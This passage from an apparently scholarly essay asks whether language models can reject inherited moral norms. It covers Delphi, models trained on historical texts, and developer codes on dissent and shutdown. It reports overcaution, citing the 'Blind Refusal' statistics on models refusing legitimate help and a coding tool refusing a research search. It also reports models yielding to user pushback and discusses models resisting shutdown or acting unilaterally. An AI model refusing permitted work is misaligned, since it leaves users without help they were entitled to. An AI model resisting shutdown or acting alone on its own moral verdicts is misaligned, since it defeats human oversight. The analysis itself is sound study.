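Most people would fail some of these tests too. The user might tell the friend mainly because they have always disliked her boyfriend, and afterwards sincerely explain that she had a right to know. If they had liked the boyfriend, they might have kept quiet and cited his privacy. Their stated reason would fail the test of changing the decisive factor, but we would still say they had made a decision. An unfaithful reasoning trace is therefore not enough to show that a model decided nothing.

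Wasson and colleagues note that the order of options and the wording of a question also affect human moral judgements, and that researchers have not established whether the effects are larger in language models. People may do better than language models on transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues, whose method Wasson and colleagues followed, found that human moral judgements satisfied it under suitable statistical models. A fair comparison would give people and language models the same pairs of options in both orders.

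Failing to act on a conclusion is just as familiar in people. The user may be certain that they ought to ring the friend and still put it off for a month. If all that mattered was whether a decision had taken place, it would be a double standard to hold this against a model but not a person. But someone who has to rely on the decision has reason to treat the two differently. Lazar points out that other people and institutions help to keep human inconsistency in check, and thinks that developers might be able to build equivalents for AI systems. If the user tells their sister they will ring the friend, they can expect her to ask whether they did. Usually nobody follows up in this way with a chatbot that recommended the call, and it may have no record of its advice if the user opens a new conversation without mentioning the old one.

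## Whether a model trained on past judgements can reject past norms

A language model could weigh its options carefully, act on what it concludes, and still owe all its standards to the people whose writing it learned from. People inherit their standards too, but some later decide that what they were taught is wrong. A common argument holds that no language model could do the same:

1. A moral agent can find an inherited norm wrong and reject it.
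2. A language model learns its moral outputs from a record of past judgements.
3. A system that learns from such a record can only repeat the judgements in it or average them.
4. A language model therefore cannot reject the norms in its record, and is not a moral agent.

The first step requires the ability to reject past norms, but an agent may never use it. Most free people in slaveholding societies never rejected slavery, yet they were moral agents. The second step is true enough if the record includes what developers add in post-training, since ratings and written principles are also judgements. The third step is doubtful, although it comes close to describing one early system.

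### Delphi and its critics

In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi, a system that gave a short moral verdict on any situation a user typed in. They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which pairs brief descriptions of situations with people's judgements. The material came from five earlier datasets, all of which drew at least partly on Reddit. Crowd workers supplied judgements, and where the datasets report the workers' demographics, most were white and lived in the United States.

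Jiang and colleagues called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe about right and wrong. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) replied in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that a system that issues moral verdicts is normative, whatever its builders intended. A survey could confirm that most of these workers would call an act wrong, but a system that answers "It's wrong" is telling the user what to think. Delphi's website warned people not to use its outputs as advice, but the outputs were still worded as verdicts. Some were not about morality, such as when Delphi called it "bad" to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is sensible health advice.

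A short calculation shows how a description of opinion can become a verdict. Suppose that a share $q$ of the recorded judgements call it wrong to keep quiet about a friend's cheating partner, and that the model gives the answer "wrong" a probability of $p$. Talat and colleagues assume that training rewarded Delphi for giving the recorded judgements a high probability. For this question, that means maximising

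$$q \log p + (1-q) \log (1-p)$$

The maximum is at $p = q$, so if 60% of the judgements are "wrong", a perfectly trained model gives "wrong" a probability of 60%, which is an accurate summary of opinion. But software that always picks the more probable answer will give every user the answer that keeping quiet is wrong, and will leave out the views of the other 40%.

Talat and colleagues also object to treating the most common view as the correct one. Like Schuster and Kilov, they deny that the wisdom of crowds extends to morality. In some parts of Europe, most people hold prejudices against Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could learn those prejudices. Americans once widely accepted slavery, and that changed partly because people argued against slavery. Talat and colleagues conclude that ethics depends on continuing debate, which a fixed set of judgements cannot replace.

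They add that taking part in debate requires agency, which Delphi lacked. This objection is somewhat weaker against current chatbots. Delphi returned a phrase, whereas a current chatbot can respond to an objection by conceding part of it and producing a counterargument, so it can at least supply material for a debate. Their complaint about accountability, which anticipates the testimony gap, still stands, because Delphi's verdict on a new case was not the verdict of any particular person.

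### A record that accepts slavery

A language model could be trained only on texts from a society that accepted slavery, such as its sermons, laws, newspapers and letters. A user might then ask it whether it is wrong to own a person. If the third step is right, the model must answer that it is not, because that is the usual view in its training text.

But such records are seldom unanimous. Aristotle, who defended slavery, mentions people who thought it contrary to nature. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a petition against slavery to their fellow Quakers. A language model would continue an antislavery petition with more antislavery arguments and a planter's letter with proslavery ones, so it does not reduce these texts to one average opinion. The third step is therefore false as it stands. Still, this ability does not commit the model to either view. If it usually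 answers a plain question about slavery as the planter would, it has learned the dissenters' arguments, but they do not guide its advice.

Now suppose someone removes every text that criticises slavery from a model's training data. The Germantown petition relied on a principle its readers already accepted, that people should treat others as they would want to be treated. Texts stating that principle would remain, as would reports of whippings and of families sold apart. A model could apply the principle to these reports and conclude that slavery is wrong, although no remaining text says so. Learning from examples does not rule this out, since a model can also add two numbers that nobody has ever written side by side.

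However, a person can resolve a conflict between a principle and a custom by changing either one, as with Singer's drowning child. Many slaveholders kept the custom by denying that the principle covered enslaved people. To reject slavery, a model would have to judge that no difference between free and enslaved people justified this exception. Training it to predict a record in which most writers made the exception would push it towards making the exception too.

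Defenders of the third step also have to explain how people reject norms. Children in that society learned morality from what came before, just as the model did, and some grew up to oppose slavery. If learning from an inherited record made this impossible, nobody could have done it. Defenders therefore need to name something that people have and a model lacks, and the best candidate is experience.

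| What the record contains | How a model could come to criticise slavery | How a person could |
|---|---|---|
| Defences of slavery and a few dissenters | By drawing on the dissenters' arguments | By reading or meeting the dissenters |
| No dissent, but general principles and reports of cruelty | By applying the principles to the reports | In the same way, or from experience |
| No dissent, no reports of cruelty, and an exception for slaves in every principle | Probably only if a user supplied what was missing | By being enslaved, or by seeing what slavery does |

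In the last case, the model is at a disadvantage compared with the person because it has no independent access to the facts. This limitation is serious in practice because the people a norm harms most have often been the least able to publish. Enslaved people knew from experience what slavery was like, but few could put that knowledge on record. A user can tell a model what its training data leaves out, but on Véliz's view a system that has never felt pain would still not understand why that information matters.

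### Models trained only on old texts

Researchers have built models somewhat like the imagined one. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several whose training texts end between 1875 and 1930. Asking a modern model to answer as a Victorian would be a poor substitute. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) warns that models trained in the present may bring in present-day norms however carefully researchers prompt them.

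The models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) were trained on Polish texts written before 1918, and they reproduce the antisemitism of the period. When prompted with "The Jewish question in Galicia", a model with 107 million parameters continued with a stock figure of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and one with 349 million imitated a demographic study, with invented figures of 700,000 foreign Jews against 82,000 in the whole province. The larger model continued a neutral opening for a news report from Warsaw with a birth notice.

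These few samples show that the models learned the prejudice along with the language. They do not show whether the models could criticise it, because a prompt that only names the topic leads a model to write the usual newspaper column, not to judge whether that column is fair. Both models are also very small by current standards, so even a failure to criticise the prejudice might reflect a general lack of ability.

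Talkie is a chatbot with 13 billion parameters, trained on English texts published before 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had it complete sentences about contested conduct, such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household. Each completion gave a verdict and a reason. In an experiment with 240 people, about half talked with Talkie and tried to predict its verdicts, while the others did the same with GPT-5.5. Before and after, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the Talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group.

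Talkie's verdicts apparently gave participants a lower opinion of the period's morals, as one would expect if the model had inherited the period's norms. But Yakura and colleagues caution that such a model does not establish what people at the time believed. Their procedure could also have hidden answers that departed from those norms. They sampled each model's answer to an item repeatedly and, among the clear and coherent answers, favoured the most common position. If Talkie sometimes approved of the working wife, participants may never have seen those answers, much as a verdict like Delphi's leaves out the minority view.

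None of this tests the slavery case, because even the earliest cutoff, 1875, falls after abolition in the British Empire and the United States, when the arguments against slavery were already in print. A direct test would use a model trained on texts from before the antislavery movement, with any remaining criticism of slavery removed. Researchers would ask it how people should treat one another, describe how an enslaved man lived, and ask whether his owner had done wrong. They would also need to ask about a harmless custom in the same way, to check that the model doesn't condemn whatever the question seems to suggest is wrong.

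Lazar asks why modern models learn good moral reasoning from text that also contains so much bad reasoning, and how far post-training brings out what a model has already learned. Until researchers can answer these questions, a modern chatbot's condemnation of slavery is weak evidence that it could have reached that view had most of its training text opposed it, because almost everyone whose recent writing it learned from condemns slavery too.

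### Four ways to reject a norm

Rejecting a norm can mean criticizing it, refusing to follow it, or urging others to abandon it, and someone can do one without the others. As a young clerk in colonial New Jersey, the Quaker John Woolman wrote a bill of sale for an enslaved woman because his employer told him to, though he recalls in his *Journal* saying at the time that he thought keeping slaves was inconsistent with Christianity. Later he refused to write such documents, and he spent years urging other Quakers to free the people they held.

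| Achievement | What Woolman did | What current models do |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a criticism of a norm | Told his employer that slavekeeping was un-Christian | They do this readily |
| Holding to it under pressure | Kept arguing with slaveholding Quakers | Results are mixed |
| Acting on it | Refused to write documents that transferred slaves | They do this sometimes, and much less often than they state criticisms |
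| Revising one's own standards | Stopped accepting an employer's order as an excuse | They can do so within a conversation, but there is little sign of lasting revision |

The evidence on whether models hold to a criticism is mixed because pressure takes different forms. Models mostly stood by their own moral arguments under critical questioning, but Claude sometimes gave in when users pushed back in conversations about their relationships. A model that holds to a criticism for good reasons should keep it when a user is merely annoyed, but drop it when the user shows that it is based on a mistake.

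Revision is the hardest to find. A chatbot may concede that a standard it applied was too harsh, but its parameters normally stay the same after training, so it will probably apply the old standard to the next user. Lasting changes come mostly from developers retraining the model. Woolman, by contrast, revised his standard himself and applied the new one to the next case. A model could contribute to its own revision, for example if developers trained the next version on criticisms it had made, but people would still decide which criticisms to use.

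### When users ask for help with bad rules

To find out whether models act on their criticisms, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, studied requests for help in breaking rules. They had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,290 such requests, involving 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and housing associations. Most of the requests gave one of four kinds of reason for not complying:

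- The authority had no right to make the rule, for example because it had exceeded its jurisdiction.
- The rule itself was unjust, absurd or obsolete.
- The rule was sound, but the authority applied it unfairly, for example retroactively.
- The rule was valid, but the user had a compelling reason to break it.

The rest were control cases, in which the rule was just and the model should refuse. An automated check kept only cases in which a reasonable, politically moderate observer would see the problem at once.

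Pattison and colleagues gave the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families. GPT-5.4 then classified each response as helping, refusing outright or deflecting, without being told which model had written it. Deflections included sympathy, general information and suggestions to try legal channels. The reported refusal rate includes deflections, because the user still could not do what they had asked about.

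When there was good reason not to comply with a rule, the models refused 75.4% of requests for help. They helped with the other 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of control requests, so whether a rule deserved compliance had some effect on their responses. Refusal rates varied greatly between model families. The five GPT-5.4 configurations refused 89% to 92% of the requests that deserved help, and turning on reasoning did not lower that rate. Grok 4 refused only 42%, but it also helped with a third of the control requests. Claude and Gemini did best and most consistently addressed whether a rule was legitimate, but no model both helped often against bad rules and firmly refused to undermine good ones.

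Pattison and colleagues say that Grok 4 is more permissive, not more discriminating, but whether that is right depends on the measure. Grok 4's help rate was 24.5 percentage points higher when help was deserved than when it was not, slightly more than the average difference of 20.3. But it was only 1.7 times as likely to help when help was deserved, compared with almost six times for the models as a whole. The GPT-5.4 configurations help so rarely that their difference cannot exceed 11 points.

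Some refusals may have been justified. Lazar later wrote that the team had made sure no harm would follow if a model helped, but the paper is more cautious. One of its checks flagged 57.4% of the cases that deserved help as ones where a useful answer would require inherently dangerous knowledge, for example about fraud or computer security. Models still refused 59.6% of the remaining cases, so the danger of misuse explains only some of the refusals.

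In 56.5% of the refusals, the model discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed. Pattison and colleagues infer that models often recognise that a rule is questionable and refuse anyway, which would put them in roughly the same position as Woolman when he wrote the bill of sale. That may be right, but a response counted as discussing the question even if it concluded that the rule was fine. Human reviewers also found fewer such discussions than GPT-5.4 did.

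The study has no human comparison either. A sensible friend, asked how to get around a landlord's unfair rule, might suggest a tenants' advice service, and the study would count that as a refusal. Lazar's group hopes to find out how many of its questions would get useful answers on internet forums. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the 75.4% is excessive.

Lazar attributes blind refusal to post-training, not to a lack of ability, and particularly blames OpenAI's model spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. On this account, training models to follow the rules that apply to them also leads them to enforce the rules that apply to their users, even when those rules are absurd or unjust. While preparing the study, Lazar found that OpenAI's coding tool Codex flatly refused to search for examples of people seeking such help. Claude explained its reluctance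 and stopped objecting once Lazar had addressed its concerns.

The differences between model families fit this explanation but do not prove it. A stronger test would compare each model with a version without post-training, as Cheung and colleagues did for the bias towards answering "no". Successors to the models tested in *Blind Refusal* may also refuse more or less often than those models did.

### Dissent within developers' rules

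Developers decide in advance what a model may do when it disagrees. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026, saying it hoped that neither its own mistakes nor those of Claude's time and place would limit Claude's ethics. Claude may disagree with Anthropic, voice its objections and decline tasks it considers seriously wrong, as a conscientious objector would. It must not deceive, sabotage, or resist shutdown or retraining to pursue a disagreement. It may reach unconventional conclusions when discussing ethics, but should keep a strong default towards conventional behaviour.

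In September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page document that aims to keep people in control of very capable AI (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, describes it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

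A model that obeys such rules may still be able to see that one of them is bad. A civil servant who applies a benefits rule she thinks unjust, and tells her superiors so, has not lost her moral judgement. Compliance is evidence that a model cannot reject a rule only if the model would comply even if it were free not to. Researchers could test this by changing what the operator permits. Suppose a model refuses to help anyone evade a curfew. If it helps people evade an unjust curfew but not a just one once the operator allows it, a constraint explains the earlier refusal. If it treats both curfews alike whatever its instructions, inability is the better explanation.

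A model constrained to follow rules may also become unable to assess whether they are just, if training never rewards it for doing so. The model also differs from the civil servant, who accepted her job and can resign, because its developer trains it both to follow the rules and to endorse them. Its stated agreement with its constitution is therefore weak evidence that it has made those rules its own, as Keshet would require of a moral agent.

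There are good reasons to want models that comply. A model that rejects a widely accepted norm may have seen what the abolitionists saw, or it may have followed a clever argument to a terrible conclusion, and people cannot yet reliably tell which. Suppose a share $c$ of a model's rejections are correct, acting on a correct one does an amount of good $b$, and acting on a mistaken one does an amount of harm $h$. Acting on its rejections does more good than harm only if

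$$c > \frac{h}{b+h}$$

If acting on a mistaken rejection of a norm does ten times as much harm as acting on a correct one does good, the model's rejections must be correct about 91% of the time to break even. Many copies of the same model also run at once, so one mistake could affect many people before anyone noticed. Stating a criticism carries much less risk, because people can examine it before anyone acts on it. This supports rules that let a model object openly but limit how it may act on the objection.

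Compliance does harm when the norm is bad enough. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, US officials could order ordinary citizens to help capture people who had escaped from slavery. A model that obeyed every law would have helped the slave catchers. A model acting as a conscientious objector under Anthropic's rules could have declined, but it could not have sent them the wrong way, even though many people would now consider that the right thing to do. Anyone who favours such rules has to accept outcomes like this in exchange for protection against models that are confidently wrong.

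Talat and colleagues would rather avoid the dilemma by building machines that do no moral reasoning. A seat belt protects people without understanding ethics, and they think AI systems could similarly follow safety rules while people make the decisions. This works for a device with a single function, but it is harder to arrange for an AI agent that encounters situations nobody wrote a rule for.

The case for compliance concerns a model's own conduct, so it does not justify blindly refusing to help users get round rules. A developer can forbid a model to break the rules that bind it and still let it tell a tenant how to get round a housing policy that discriminates against families. The tenant then decides what to do and is responsible for it. Refusing such requests also does cumulative harm. Pattison and colleagues point out that people have long shared advice about bad rules on public forums.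 If they turn to chatbots instead and the chatbots refuse, that public record will stop growing, and later models will have less dissent to learn from.
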